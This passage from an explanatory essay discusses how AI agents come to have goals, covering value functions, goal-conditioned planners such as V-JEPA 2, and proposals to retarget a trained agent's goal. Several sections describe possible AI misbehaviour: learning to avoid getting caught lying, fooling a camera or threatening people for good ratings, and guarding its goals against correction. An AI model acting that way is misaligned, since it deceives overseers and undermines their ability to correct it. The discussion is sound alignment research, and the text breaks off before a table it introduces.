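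Demski did not accept the first half of this. Given the whole imagined trip, a reward function returns one number for each moment, while a value function returns a single number that should also count the slump after the candy, even if the imagined trip ends before the slump. Something that predicts reward moment by moment is an estimated reward function, and calling it a value function loses a distinction that the field introduced on purpose. Byrnes conceded that he had carelessly switched between the two, and his essay now compares the value function with the sum of rewards.

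The disagreement was substantive because the two kinds of estimate respond differently to news. If Byrnes hears that the store has closed, he no longer expects the plan to end with him eating candy, so he stays home. If the trip has become a habit, he may put his shoes on before he remembers the store is closed. He represents the candy as his goal on early trips, but by later trips the shoes have a stored value, much like the Q-learner's 4 for turning left.

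Demski's criterion also weakens the argument from different inputs. A function of latent variables can satisfy the Bellman equation if those variables predict reward well enough. Byrnes's remaining point is that experience often doesn't determine which values are right. For example, if an agent loses reward whenever someone catches it lying, its history fits both "lying is bad" and "getting caught lying is bad".

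Demski thought an agent should have direct access to its reward function, rather than having to learn it, and should apply it to predicted futures, for the reasons Dewey gave against reinforcement learners. Byrnes answered that his agent is closer to Dewey's design than it looks. He said it judges plans by its current value function, which serves as a utility function and which the reward function occasionally changes from outside. The agent may come to want reward, but the design doesn't force it to. Demski found this reasonable but still saw no easy way to give the agent evidence that would rule out reward as the goal.

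He also suggested a more general reading of Byrnes's value function, based on the Jeffrey–Bolker theory of decision. This theory gives a value to any proposition, including "the universe is infinite", and requires the values to fit together:

$$V(A)=P(B\mid A)\,V(A\text{ and }B)+P(\text{not }B\mid A)\,V(A\text{ and not }B)$$

Suppose a trip to the candy store is worth 5 when the store is open and −1 when it is closed, and the store is open 90% of the time. The trip must then be worth 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 1 = 4.4. Averaging over outcomes in this way is a sensible account of what it means to like an idea. But an agent that learns its values from scattered rewards may well assign the trip a value of 6, because its learning rule doesn't make it check one value against the others.

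### Heroin and the place of values

Byrnes had a similar exchange with John Wentworth in January 2025, in the comments on Wentworth's post *what is the alignment problem*. Wentworth proposes that the brain treats reward as a noisy signal of something else. If reward keeps occurring around sports cars, the brain explains this by inferring that sports cars are valuable. Byrnes asked whether this was the same as his own view, in which the planner uses a learned value function that comes to approximate the reward function.

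Wentworth said his picture differs in an important way, because the agent learns a model of the reward function and the value function is a latent variable inside that model. The model can then include other causes of reward. For example, a person can believe that heroin would produce enormous reward by hacking the reward system, and conclude that this reward would not be evidence that heroin is valuable.

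Byrnes objected that some part of the agent has to drive its decisions. He asked how the brain would come to flag a particular latent variable as "my values" and connect it to action, and what would happen if the world model contained nothing suitable. In his view, the value function is outside the world model, with the world model in the cortex and the value function in the striatum, a deeper brain structure. An adult's world model may include a representation of her values, but that representation doesn't drive her choices, just as a mental picture of her arm can't lift anything. Simple fish and young children probably lack such a representation, and they still make choices.

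He added that his view is consistent with not wanting heroin, and his writing on cocaine explains why. He has never taken cocaine and is confident that it would give him intense feelings, but he is mostly indifferent to the thought of taking it. The value function learns a lot from experience and very little from hearsay, which is why people become addicted after using cocaine but not after reading about it.

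Wentworth conceded that people sometimes do things that they can see, at that very moment, go against their values. So neither their values nor their estimates of their values can directly drive their decisions, contrary to what he had previously thought. He also had many open questions about how the brain would single out the right latent variable, and guessed that some of the structure is innate. Byrnes conceded less. He thought brains probably are systems of the general kind Wentworth described, and he agreed that adults model their own values and reason about whether a reward is misleading, but not that this reasoning directly controls what people do.

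A heroin user who wants to quit is a better test of the two accounts than someone who has never tried the drug, because both accounts explain why the non-user stays away. If the user's estimate of her own values controlled her choices, deciding that the drug's reward was misleading should be enough to make her quit, and often it isn't. This favours Byrnes's account of what drives action, though Wentworth's may still be the better account of what people mean by "values".

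Byrnes makes the same point elsewhere in the discussion, using the example of someone who stays in bed past her alarm. She desires the soft pillow, or she would get up, but the idea of herself lying there repels her, so she wouldn't say she values it. In his usage, people value a thing when both the thing and the idea of themselves pursuing it motivate them. Another commenter thought the example showed a conflict between two values. On either reading, the pillow counts as a represented goal because the thought of it keeps her in bed.

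### Goals that conflict, go in circles or change

A fixed utility function gives every state one number, so its preferences can't be circular. An agent that marks concepts as valuable can have circular preferences, because it may think of the same thing in different ways. Byrnes imagines a choice between five lovely plates (A), the same five plus ten ugly ones (B), and five plates of middling quality (C). Some people might choose B over A because it has more plates, C over B because its plates are nicer on average, and A over C for the same reason. Nobody has run this exact experiment, and one reader objected that B contains everything worth having in C. Byrnes argues that different comparisons bring different desires to mind. He expects intelligent agents to notice such circles and resolve them, as people tend to, so they may become rarer as an agent thinks more.

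Desires can also conflict. Byrnes likes candy and likes being healthy, and when he isn't hungry, his desire for health can lead him to throw the candy out, which settles the conflict for good. A reward function that designers intended to produce a balance of motives could therefore produce an agent in which one motive has disabled the rest, and it may be hard to predict which.

In 2021 Byrnes added that the brain's value function doesn't seem to have a built-in distinction between instrumental and final goals. Suppose a programmer wants to stop climate change and builds an AI to do what she wants. The AI might come to want to stop climate change for its own sake, and keep trying after she had changed her mind. In January 2026, however, Byrnes deleted a longer discussion of this idea from his introduction to brain-like AI, saying that everything in it was wrong, confused or redundant. A weaker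 version of the idea still holds without any neuroscience. A stored value carries no record of what it was for, so the Q-learner's value for turning left kept sending the agent to the spoiled cheese for three trips, even though that value was purely instrumental.

### How much should reward shape desires?

Because the value function keeps learning, new rewards can change an agent's goals. Byrnes discussed at length in 2025 how far designers should allow this. He distinguishes learning that improves the world model but leaves desires unchanged, such as hearing that the capital of Uganda is Kampala, from learning that creates a new desire, such as trying a new activity and loving it. Designers could in principle stop the second kind and let the first continue.

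They have a reason to, because the longer the second kind runs, the more closely the agent's desires fit the reward function, including its mistakes. For the robot with the camera, if "block in the bin" already predicts its reward, then "the camera reports success" isn't marked as valuable, and the robot has no desire to fool the camera. But if a photograph falls across the lens and the robot gets an unexpected reward, whatever it was thinking about is marked as valuable. Byrnes expects a capable agent that learns from human feedback to discover much worse strategies, such as threatening people's families to get good ratings.

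He thinks stopping all such learning after a fixed time is too crude, because the agent may learn the wrong desire first. He doubts that "don't mislead people" is a simpler idea than "don't get caught misleading people". He expects an agent to learn the second earlier, since the penalty comes when someone gets annoyed.

More selective methods exist. Designers could edit the critic to install a goal and then protect it from change. Or the agent may protect its own goals, as Byrnes does when he avoids cigarettes so that he won't start wanting them. He expects capable agents to do this by default, whether or not their designers like the goals, but he doesn't think it is inevitable, because people are often glad that their desires have changed.

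Human compassion may involve a third method. Byrnes suggests that the brain learns to recognise other people's feelings when they are physically present, and that it keeps using this ability when they aren't but mostly stops updating it. Someone who could profit by hurting aliens too far away ever to retaliate would still feel bad whenever he thought about them, so he wouldn't learn to enjoy the profit. An AI whose reward depended only on visible behaviour would have nothing to stop it from hurting them for profit.

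Shaping desires too little is also dangerous, because which goals the agent keeps may then depend on accidents of early training. Its concepts also keep changing as it learns, so a goal such as "human flourishing" may come to cover things that nobody intended. An AI without human-like drives can't consult its own feelings about a strange new case, as people can. Byrnes expects some of its mistakes to be blatant, and he offers no solution to the dilemma.

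Byrnes returned to the subject in July 2026 in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, which considers giving AI two human drives. The first rewards the agent for thinking that others feel good. Byrnes fears that this drive alone would produce an agent that keeps everyone on heroin drips. The second rewards the agent for thinking that people it admires approve of it. In humans, this drive grows into pride in being honest or helpful, which need not aim at any state of the world. For example, people can care how they would look to a cartoon character without trying to bring the character to life and win its approval. So the kind of agent Byrnes describes can have some goals that are world states and others that are not.

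Byrnes is unsure whether pride of this kind would survive in an agent much more powerful than everyone around it. He admits that when he feels tempted to lie, he thinks of getting caught.

### The evidence from the brain

Adam Marblestone, who argued in 2016 that evolution gave the brain many specialised training signals, assessed Byrnes's neuroscience in Asterisk. He found support for Byrnes's broad division of the brain into a part that learns almost everything and a mostly innate part that supplies rewards. A 2023 study by Fei Chen and colleagues found a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, where Byrnes places the innate part. A large set of built-in drives would probably need more cell types than a general learning system.

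Songbirds provide more specific evidence. A young bird memorises an older bird's song and then practises, and its dopamine neurons signal whether each note came closer to the memory or further from it. When the bird sings to a mate, the same circuits suppress this error signal. Reward here depends on what the bird has learned and what it is doing at the time. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of a learning centre. This fits Byrnes's more recent proposal that the brain has hundreds or thousands of learned predictors for things like sweet tastes and crying, including one for overall value.

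Many predictors help explain sudden changes of desire. Nausea makes the plan to eat cake unpleasant before a person has any new experience of cake. In what Byrnes calls the Dead Sea salt experiment, rats had learned to avoid a cue for an intensely salty taste, but were drawn to it once they were short of salt. An agent with a single mark on each concept would have kept avoiding the cue until it had tasted the salt again. If one predictor predicts salt and an innate circuit detects that the body needs it, the circuit can override the old mark at once.

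This evidence supports the existence of many innate drives better than it supports the claim that people plan towards learned concepts. Flies could have 20 teaching signals without imagining a future. Marblestone calls the theory "far from validated in its details" and thinks testing it properly would take large brain-mapping projects and several years. Byrnes wrote in *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025) that his account of social instincts still needs experimental data "to ground the armchair hypothesizing". Engineers could build an agent to his design even if the brain works differently, but he is confident that such an agent could reach human-level intelligence largely because he believes the brain already works this way.

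## The view that a goal is a separate representation the agent can choose

In Byrnes's design, an agent's wants are spread across everything it has learned to value. People also use "goal" more narrowly, for one outcome, such as getting a snack or founding a company, that someone picks, keeps in mind for a while and then achieves or drops. Seth Herd, an AI safety researcher who spent two decades building neural-network models of the brain, thinks this narrower kind of goal matters a great deal. He distinguishes three ways a system can steer itself, and the system chooses a goal only in the third.

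### Three kinds of steering

In the first kind, the critic affects the agent only through training, and the agent doesn't consult it when acting. If an agent gets reward for finding diamonds, its critic learns which situations tend to lead to diamonds, and training strengthens actions that reach those situations. Herd compares the resulting behaviour to opening the fridge whenever he walks past, hungry or not. He is reluctant to call this a steering system, although he thinks enough training can make such behaviour flexible, so that he eventually leaves the fridge shut when he is full.

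In the second kind, the agent predicts the outcomes of its options and the critic scores those predicted outcomes. AlphaZero does this, and Herd thinks people do too when they look a few moves ahead in a game.

In the third kind, the agent chooses an outcome and uses its representation of that outcome to plan. Someone who wants a snack can reason backward from the snack to the shop that sells it, and from the shop to the front door. Each step can become a goal that the person plans for in the same way. Herd expects this to help most with large problems, such as engineering projects that break down into hundreds of smaller problems, though he admitted in 2023 that AI experiments had shown only weak benefits from breaking problems up.

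In the maze, the mixed agent that plans one turn ahead has the second kind of steering, because it never treats any one box as its destination. The backward planner has the third kind.

Herd calls all three kinds goal-directed to some degree, including AlphaZero, but he argues that planning with a value function doesn't let a system choose its goals. For example, AlphaZero has no input for a request to move its king to the far side of the board, and its value network would be useless for that task until engineers retrained it.

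The agent still needs some way to choose its goal. Herd thinks that what people call their values are a critic's estimates of future reward, and *Human preferences as RL critic values* extends this to subgoals, such as writing one function of a larger program. The third kind of steering therefore depends on the second. A person may pick the snack because her critic rates it highly, but once she has picked it, the goal of her plan is to get the snack.

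### Policies that take the goal as an input

An agent can accept a new goal without planning at all. A goal-conditioned value function takes a goal $g$ as an extra input, and in its simplest form it obeys a Bellman equation with a separate reward for each goal:

$$Q^*(s,a,g)=\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\mathbb{I}(s'=g)+\gamma\,\mathbb{I}(s'\neq g)\max_{a'}Q^*(s',a',g)\Big]$$

$$\pi(s,g)=\arg\max_a Q^*(s,a,g)$$

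Here $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, so the agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching $g$ and the episode ends there. The policy $\pi$ selects the action with the highest value for the current goal. A Q-learner can learn these values from experience.

In the maze, the agent now stores 24 numbers instead of six. With a discount factor of 0.9, these are its values at the start:

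| Goal | Turn left | Turn right |
|---|---|---|
| Left box at A | 0.9 | 0 |
| Right box at A | 0.9 | 0 |
| Left box at B | 0 | 0.9 |
| Right box at B | 0 | 0.9 |

Suppose the agent also keeps a list of what each box is worth and always aims for the best one. When the cheese spoils, one entry in the list falls from 4 to 1. The agent then aims for the right-hand box at B and turns right immediately, so it passes the revaluation test. It also succeeds where the successor representation failed, when the left-hand box at B becomes the only one worth anything, because it stores the best route to every box and not just where its old policy led. The 24 numbers amount to a crude map, but the agent never uses them to predict a next state. If someone swaps two passages and the agent relearns only the junctions, it will still make the wrong turn at the start.

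Learning every goal by trial and error is slow. A common remedy, hindsight relabelling, treats the place where the agent ended up as if it had been the goal all along. A trip that aimed for cheese and ended at bread then teaches the route to bread. Engineers can even drop reward and train the policy to imitate recorded actions, by maximising

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi(a_t\mid s_t,\; g=s_{t+k})\big]$$

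which makes the recorded action $a_t$ more likely when the goal is the state that followed $k$ steps later. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, adapted a robot policy called Octo in this way, using camera images up to 20 steps later as goals. Octo therefore has a selected goal without a designed world model, while AlphaZero has a model without a selected goal.

### Planning towards a picture

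Assran and colleagues trained the Octo policy as a rival to their own planner, which combines a selected goal with a learned model. They built the planner in two stages:

1. An encoder learned from more than a million hours of internet video by filling in hidden parts of each clip. It predicts learned features of the missing parts instead of pixels, so it can ignore details that nobody could predict, like the position of every leaf on a tree. It turns one camera frame into about 360,000 numbers.
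2. With the encoder frozen, a second network learned from under 62 hours of video of a robot arm. Given the current features, the arm's position and an action, it predicts the features of the next frame. The videos had no reward or task labels, and they included failed attempts.

To set a task, an engineer gives the robot a picture of the finished scene. The encoder turns the picture into features $z_g$, and the planner looks for the actions $a_{1:T}$ that minimise

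$$\mathcal{E}(a_{1:T})=\big\lVert P(a_{1:T};\,s_k,z_k)-z_g\big\rVert_1$$

$P$ stands for the features predicted after $T$ actions, starting from arm position $s_k$ and features $z_k$. The bars mean "add up the absolute differences". If the prediction were (3, 1, 4) and the goal (2, 1, 6), the distance would be 1 + 0 + 2 = 3.

The planner tries a batch of random actions, keeps those whose predicted results come closest to the goal, and samples the next batch near them. After several rounds, it carries out the first action and replans. In one comparison, it planned one action ahead, tried 800 samples in each of ten rounds, and took 16 seconds per action.

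This planner has neither a reward nor a learned value function, which makes it a difficult case for both sides of the argument about which of the two planners aim at. It scores a plan by how close the result comes to a goal image, so changing the image gives the same networks a different task.

Assran and colleagues tested the planner and the Octo policy on arms in two labs that had contributed nothing to the training data, with ten trials per task in each lab. The average success rates were:

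| Task | Planner | Octo policy |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% |

The two systems had different networks and training data, so planning may not explain the whole gap. But Octo learned from far more robot data, which makes the planner's lead more impressive.

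The planner did better at picking up and placing a box than at just grasping one, but the engineers had chosen subgoals for the longer task. They supplied two extra pictures, one of the gripped object and one of the object near its destination, and the planner switched between pictures after a fixed number of steps. The system was also sensitive to the camera's position, and the team tried several positions by hand before finding one that worked. Longer plans were difficult because prediction errors accumulate and the search becomes too large.

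Without the extra pictures, distance to the goal can mislead the planner. To move a cup, the arm may first have to move away from where it will finish, which makes the scene look less like the final picture. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) reports that the same kind of planner, given only the final picture, never succeeded at picking up and placing a cup or a box. The study added a second model that predicts in longer jumps. The planner uses it to find a rough route to the goal, takes the first predicted scene on that route as a subgoal, and works out the detailed movements with the original model. It succeeded in 70% of 50 trials with the cup and 60% of 50 with the box. This planner implements Herd's subgoals, though it finds them by searching forward.

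The same study compared planners with goal-conditioned policies in simulated mazes with unfamiliar layouts. On the longest routes, the planner with subgoals succeeded 83% of the time and the planner without them 44%. The better of two goal-conditioned policies, which also sets its own subgoals, succeeded 48% of the time. Planning with a model therefore did not always work better than a policy for reaching a chosen goal.

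Larger models help too. In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus and colleagues (2026) trained models with up to 8 billion parameters on data from 12 kinds of robot. Given one final picture and no subgoals, the largest succeeded at 67% of grasps, 50% of lifts and 27% of pick-and-place attempts on a real arm. In one simulated task, the arm had to push an object and return to its starting pose, so the starting scene and the goal differed only in where the object was. No model succeeded until training had used around 10²² arithmetic operations, much more than was needed for moving the arm to a given position. A weaker model can match the arm's position in the goal picture but not the object's. *Slot-JEPA* (2026) predicts in terms of objects instead of image patches, and its planner succeeded in 86.1% of 108 test cases with up to two goal stages, compared with 35.2% for a successor of V-JEPA 2.

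These goals are easy to replace, but they specify how a scene looks, so a photograph of the finished scene placed over the camera lens would satisfy them. A planner whose model covers only the arm's movement is unlikely to find this plan, but a more capable one might.

### Aiming at a target and maximising a score

A planner that minimises distance to a goal can also be described as maximising a score equal to minus the distance. Whether the two really differ also matters for people and animals, since they receive no score from the world. An animal that eats an apple gets a taste and has to work out what that taste is worth.

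Juechems and Summerfield, in *Where does value come from?*, propose that an animal represents both its present internal state $\theta_t$ and a desired state $\theta^*$. Reward is then the progress made in one step:

$$\delta_t=\lVert\theta_t-\theta^*\rVert \qquad\qquad R_{t+1}=\delta_t-\delta_{t+1}$$

Suppose an animal is 4 units short of water and 2 units short of food. Its straight-line distance from the desired state is $\sqrt{4^2+2^2}=4.47$. A unit of water reduces this to 3.61, a reward of 0.87, while a unit of food reduces it to 4.12, a reward of 0.35. The animal should therefore drink, but once it has had enough water, another drink brings no reward.

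Juechems and Summerfield extend this idea to goals that people learn, such as financial security or professional status. It would explain why some taxi drivers go home once they have earned a fixed amount, even on days when customers are plentiful. The researchers concede that it doesn't explain why animals keep eating after experimenters have put food directly into their stomachs, or why people buy shoes on impulse.

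Adding up these rewards over time cancels every distance except the first and last:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}R_{t+1}=\delta_0-\delta_T$$

Without discounting, then, an agent that maximises total reward of this kind makes the same choices as one that tries to finish as close as possible to the desired state. The two agents can differ when the desired state changes, because an agent that has stored only the resulting values must relearn them, as the Q-learner did.

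The difference between a target and a score is clearer when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose one plan will certainly end 3 steps from the target, and another is equally likely to end on the target or 5 steps away. The second plan has the smaller average distance (2.5 against 3), but the first has the smaller average squared distance (9 against 12.5). Both measures rank individual outcomes in the same order, and an agent can't work out which measure to use from the target alone.

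The forum post *On Goal-Models* argues that it is often wrong to ask how an agent would choose between gambles on imperfect outcomes. It contrasts utility functions, which score every possible world by fairly simple features, with "goal-models", which represent in detail how one wants the world to be. An architect may have a detailed idea of a perfect cathedral without being able to say how she would choose between gambles on flawed ones. A rocket locked on to a target checks whether it is on course and corrects itself, without calculating how bad each possible miss would be. The question doesn't arise for V-JEPA 2 either, because its model predicts only one outcome for each plan. But an agent that faces real risks has to choose between gambles, and its choices may be inconsistent unless it has something like a score for each outcome.

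Steering like the rocket's works best near the target. *On Goal-Models* gives the example of a high-school student who wants to run a major company but is so far from that goal that she must first choose between long-term plans. Juechems and Summerfield use a similar student to make the opposite point. She decides to become a lawyer and then acts to reduce her distance from that goal, so she doesn't have to compare an impossible number of futures. The robot results support *On Goal-Models*, since distance to the final picture was a good guide for reaching but useless for moving a cup. But the future lawyer also has subgoals, first her exams and then law school, and the robot did much better once it had subgoals too.

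### Learning first and choosing the goal afterwards

Herd uses his account of steering to propose a way of controlling AI. Because several goals can fit the same rewards, he would let a system learn about the world by any effective method, then pause its training and select its goal from the concepts it has formed. He compares this to teaching an alien what kindness is. In his view, reading the alien's mind and signaling when it is thinking of kindness would be more reliable than showing it many kind acts and hoping it draws the right conclusion.

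Byrnes has a plan of this sort for agents of his design. The agent first learns, perhaps from videos, until it has the concept of human flourishing. Researchers find which parts of its network become active when someone in a video talks about human flourishing, and check what else activates them. They then edit the critic to give this concept a very high value and everything else zero. In the simple formula with one mark per concept, they might set "human flourishing" to 100 and all the others to 0. *We have promising alignment plans with low taxes*, another of Herd's essays, describes this as evoking a concept in the part of the agent that learns and setting the weights from there to the critic.

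Byrnes imagines someone who hears the person she most admires say that the moon is wonderful, and comes to love it. She might collect moon-themed cards, train as an astronaut and oppose anyone who planned to blow the moon up. She wouldn't tape a paper circle to her ceiling and make herself believe it was the moon, because she would judge the idea by her present values. Byrnes hopes an edited agent would treat human flourishing the same way. He calls the editing plan mediocre and can't predict what such an agent would eventually do, but *My AGI safety research* (2025) still lists it as one of his two general approaches.

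Herd's next example is Wentworth's 2022 proposal to "retarget the search". His post *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* assumes that a trained AI has an internal concept for something people would want it to aim at, such as what its user intends, and a general-purpose search process that can work towards different targets. Researchers would find both inside the network and connect them, so that the search worked towards the chosen concept. Wentworth thinks this would completely solve the problem of an AI learning a different goal from the one its designers intended. The designers would still have to choose the right target, and he wouldn't want to try the method on a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be disastrous.

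The last example is much easier to carry out. A language-model agent typically starts with a written request to plan how to achieve something, so anyone can select its goal by writing a sentence.

Herd himself gives a reason to think written goals are weaker than the other two. A reader pointed out that a boy whose mother tells him not to hit people cares about the rule only because he cares about her. Herd replied that telling a child this only suggests a goal, while editing a critic would set the goal's value directly. By that standard, a written instruction is also a suggestion, and whether the agent sticks to it depends on how the model was trained.

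### Can researchers find the goal and set it?

Another reader doubted that Herd's proposal was an alternative to training by reward, because training a language model with human feedback may also select among concepts the model already has. Herd agreed, and said that "explicit goal selection" might have been a better name. He still thinks human feedback selects poorly specified goals, such as doing what people like in certain contexts. The two methods therefore differ in precision, but selecting a concept directly is more precise only if researchers can tell which concept they have selected.

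Identifying the right concept may be hard. Byrnes points out that the activity researchers find might stand for "someone saying 'human flourishing' in a video" rather than human flourishing itself. *The pointer resolution problem* argues that an AI's concepts of what people care about may be very fuzzy. An agent's own intentions are harder still to identify. To find the concept "I am being helpful", researchers would have to observe the agent when it is sincerely helpful, but it might only be acting that way for some other purpose.

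Herd also accepts that the meaning of even the right concept can change while any part of the network keeps learning. He therefore prefers a modest goal, such as doing what people mean and checking with them, and expects people to keep the ability to correct the system. Wentworth suggests retargeting repeatedly during training. Byrnes thinks a practical agent needs to store values for useful steps. If so, setting every other value to zero wouldn't stop the edited agent from coming to value those steps as ends in themselves.

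The critic might also be the wrong place to intervene. A commenter on *Human preferences as RL critic values* argued that much of what a person values is stored in the part of the brain that selects actions. Herd replied that the critic trained that part's habits and also evaluates outcomes directly whenever someone thinks ahead. If he is right, editing a critic would change an agent's plans immediately but its habits only gradually.

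The most serious objection is that a trained network may have no separate goal to replace. In the comments on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, Shah doubted that powerful systems would rely on general-purpose search, because searching takes a lot of computation and training favours efficiency. A system might consider only ten plans, in which case most of the work of finding a good plan would lie in generating those ten. Another commenter gave the example of the chess program Stockfish, whose search could in principle work for any goal but whose shortcuts for judging positions only help with winning. Someone who wanted it to maximise its number of pawns would have to replace nearly everything that makes it fast.

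Wentworth replied that many shortcuts depend on the environment rather than the goal. In a maze, for example, a program can estimate the length of a route to any destination by ignoring the walls and measuring in a straight line. He also noted that people apply the same general abilities to finding housing for 13 guests and to shipping books abroad. Shah asked what would happen to the part that sets problems for the search. Wentworth said researchers should change only the outermost target and leave the search free to set its own subproblems. Shah agreed that this design was plausible and saw no strong reason why retargeting it would fail, though he still expected real systems to be more specialised. Researchers have since partly redirected a small maze-solving network by editing its activations.

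Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025) raise a different doubt in *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, which questions whether a goal can be separated from a world model. They propose that goals determine which differences an agent represents. To someone who just wants to walk to the park, all routes are equivalent. If she also wants coffee, she has to distinguish the routes that pass a café from those that don't. On this account, a new goal may require an agent to change which differences it represents.

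V-JEPA 2 is a partial counterexample because its encoder learned from video before anyone gave it a goal and stayed the same when the goal changed. MuZero fits the account much better. Its model can treat cheese and bread as the same thing when they are worth the same, so it may have no separate concept of cheese to select as a goal.

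## The view that goals are an observer's description

Herd and Wentworth hope to find an agent's goal inside its network and replace it. Another view is that even a planner may contain no goal, and that people say an agent has one because this helps them predict what it will do. How well that description works depends partly on who is predicting. One argument for this view is based on the agent's size.

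### Goals that fit inside an agent

Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, wrote in *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* (2023) that steering towards specific states of the world is a simple and obvious way for a mind to do hard scientific work. A commenter objected that no realistic agent can literally do this, because an agent is smaller than the world it is part of and can't contain a detailed description of the whole. *Embedded Agency* lists a similar obstacle to a theory of real agents, which is that they have to rely on models that fit inside the world they model.

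A row of 30 light switches has about a billion possible settings, and the real world has far more possible states than that. An agent with ten bits of memory can be in only 1,024 states, so it can represent at most 1,024 of the switch settings exactly.

The reply was that a goal need only be a criterion that picks out a set of possible worlds. The example was a preference for an odd number of promethium atoms within 100 light years of the Milky Way's centre of gravity. Anyone who knows what "odd", "promethium" and "light year" mean can understand this preference without modelling a galaxy in detail. Likewise, the agent with ten bits can aim to have an odd number of switches on. It walks along the row, remembers only where it is and whether the count so far is odd, and flips the last switch if the total is even. About half a billion settings satisfy this goal, and the agent never represents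 any of them in full.

The objector answered that an agent can approximate steering towards world states but can't literally steer towards a detailed one. That is true. Even V-JEPA 2's detailed picture of a finished scene leaves out nearly everything in the building, so anyone who says that an agent has a world state as its goal should mean a set of states. But this answer still allows facts about the world, rather than rewards or observations, to define the set, which is what the view that planners can aim at the world requires.

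A goal that is easy to represent may have little effect on behaviour. For example, an agent's goal might be to make the number of promethium atoms within 100 light years of the galaxy's centre odd. Unless it could count them all, it would give nearly every plan an even chance of success, so someone watching it would have no reason to suspect that it had this goal.

Bensinger uses "goal" to describe outward behaviour, so a system has goals if it selects outputs that competently steer the world towards particular states. It doesn't need a separate goal component, a model of itself, or a single goal that never changes. He contrasts such systems with the sphex, a digger wasp whose reflexes don't depend on what will happen next, though he adds that the parts of any brain look like reflexes at a small enough scale.

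Another commenter suggested that an agent can seek novelty without steering towards any particular state. Bensinger replied that such an agent has a goal in his sense if it arranges the world so that it will keep having new experiences, but not if it always picks the action least like its previous ones, regardless of the effect.

### A utility function for any behaviour

Theorems in decision theory say that an agent with consistent preferences between gambles acts as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. Some people took this to mean that any sufficiently intelligent AI would pursue goals. Shah argued in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018) that it doesn't follow, because every possible behaviour maximises some utility function. Let $h$ be everything that has happened so far and $a$ the next action. For any policy, define

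$$U(h,a)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the policy would take action } a \text{ after history } h\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The policy earns 1 at every step and any other policy earns less, so the policy maximises $U$ perfectly.

If Shah's twitching robot moves its arm up and down every second until its battery dies, its utility function gives 1 for each movement and, once the battery is flat, 1 for lying still. This function just copies what the robot does. The robot doesn't look after its battery, as it would if it really wanted to twitch as much as possible.

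The claim that a system maximises utility is more informative if the utility can depend only on the present state. For example, if the state is the position of the robot's arm, and the robot could also hold the arm still, no utility function makes twitching the single best policy. If one position is worth more than the other, the best policy is to move the arm there and leave it. If both are worth the same, twitching is no better than lying still, so the utility function gives no prediction of what the robot will do.

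This depends on what counts as part of the state. If the motor has a counter that records each movement, then a utility function that increases with the count makes twitching best again. An observer who can add anything to the state can therefore recover Shah's construction. Shah also points out that nobody has shown that an AI's utility function must be over states, and that such functions can't express everything people care about.

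The claim also has content if the utility function must be simple. With two actions and 30 steps, an arbitrary policy must specify an action after each of about a billion possible sequences of past actions. A utility function that copies this policy is just as long, and much longer than "get the cheese". Shah expects an agent that maximises an explicitly represented utility function to be goal-directed most of the time, because people or programs can write down only fairly simple functions.

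Shah argued only that intelligence alone doesn't imply goals, and he left open that people might build goal-directed AI for other reasons. Grace (2021) replied that coherence arguments can make goal-directed behaviour more likely even if they rule nothing out. Bensinger suggests that this is because inconsistent behaviour tends to waste resources, so evolution, training and self-modifying agents tend to remove it. This seems right for agents that face competition or training for results. But this explanation only works if results already matter, and the twitching robot wastes nothing as measured by its own utility function.

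### Caring about how things are done

In *Consequentialism & corrigibility* (2021), Byrnes distinguishes preferences over future states of the world from all other preferences. Suppose two robots want a block to be in a bin by the end of the day. The first cares about nothing else, so it is indifferent between carrying the block and throwing it if both are sure to work. The second also cares about having carried the block. Its preference is still about the world, but it can prefer one day to another even if both end in exactly the same state.

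Someone could rewrite this preference as one over final states by adding "and nobody threw the block" to the description of the evening. That would put the history into the state, as the counter on the motor did. Byrnes first called preferences like this "preferences over trajectories", but changed the name because it confused readers.

The distinction matters for corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off. A preference for people to stay in control throughout is hard to express as a preference about the final outcome. The distinction also adds another possible kind of goal for planners. A planner could score its plans partly by how they reach the result, and its goal would then be neither a future state nor a reward.

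The twitching robot's preferences over histories are trivial, but such preferences needn't be. If a planner compares plans by whether it carries the block in them, this comparison causes it to carry the block. The twitching robot compares nothing, and its utility function exists only in the observer's description.

### The intentional stance

*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts that every object maximises some utility function, but argues that it is better to ask when modelling an object that way is a good idea. If it is a good idea for a particular person, the object's behaviour will seem goal-directed to them.

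The philosopher Daniel Dennett had long held a similar view. He described three stances people can take to predict what a thing will do. In the physical stance, they use the laws of physics and what the thing is made of. In the design stance, they use what it was built to do. In the intentional stance, they predict its behavior by "treating it as if it were a rational agent" with beliefs and desires. He thought people are justified in attributing goals to a system when this helps them predict it.

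Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, apply this view to three of Dennett's examples. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why its path is a parabola, so physics gives a better description. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when cold" and "keep the room near 20 degrees" are about equally simple. For a Go program, "it wants to win" is much simpler than a list of its network's weights. They say this even of AlphaGo's policy network without search, so on this view an agent can have a goal without planning.

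They turned the idea into a calculation. An observer starts with equal probabilities that a system is an agent or a "device", which just reacts to its inputs. After watching it, she updates by Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{agent}\mid\text{behaviour})=\frac{P(\text{behaviour}\mid\text{agent})}{P(\text{behaviour}\mid\text{agent})+P(\text{behaviour}\mid\text{device})}$$

They tested this on a triangle moving around a grid with four coloured balloons. The triangle can be described as an agent that heads for one of the balloons but sometimes makes mistakes, or as a device that chooses its next move from its last move and what is in front of it. The table gives the negative logarithm of the probability of each path under each description, so a lower number means a better description.

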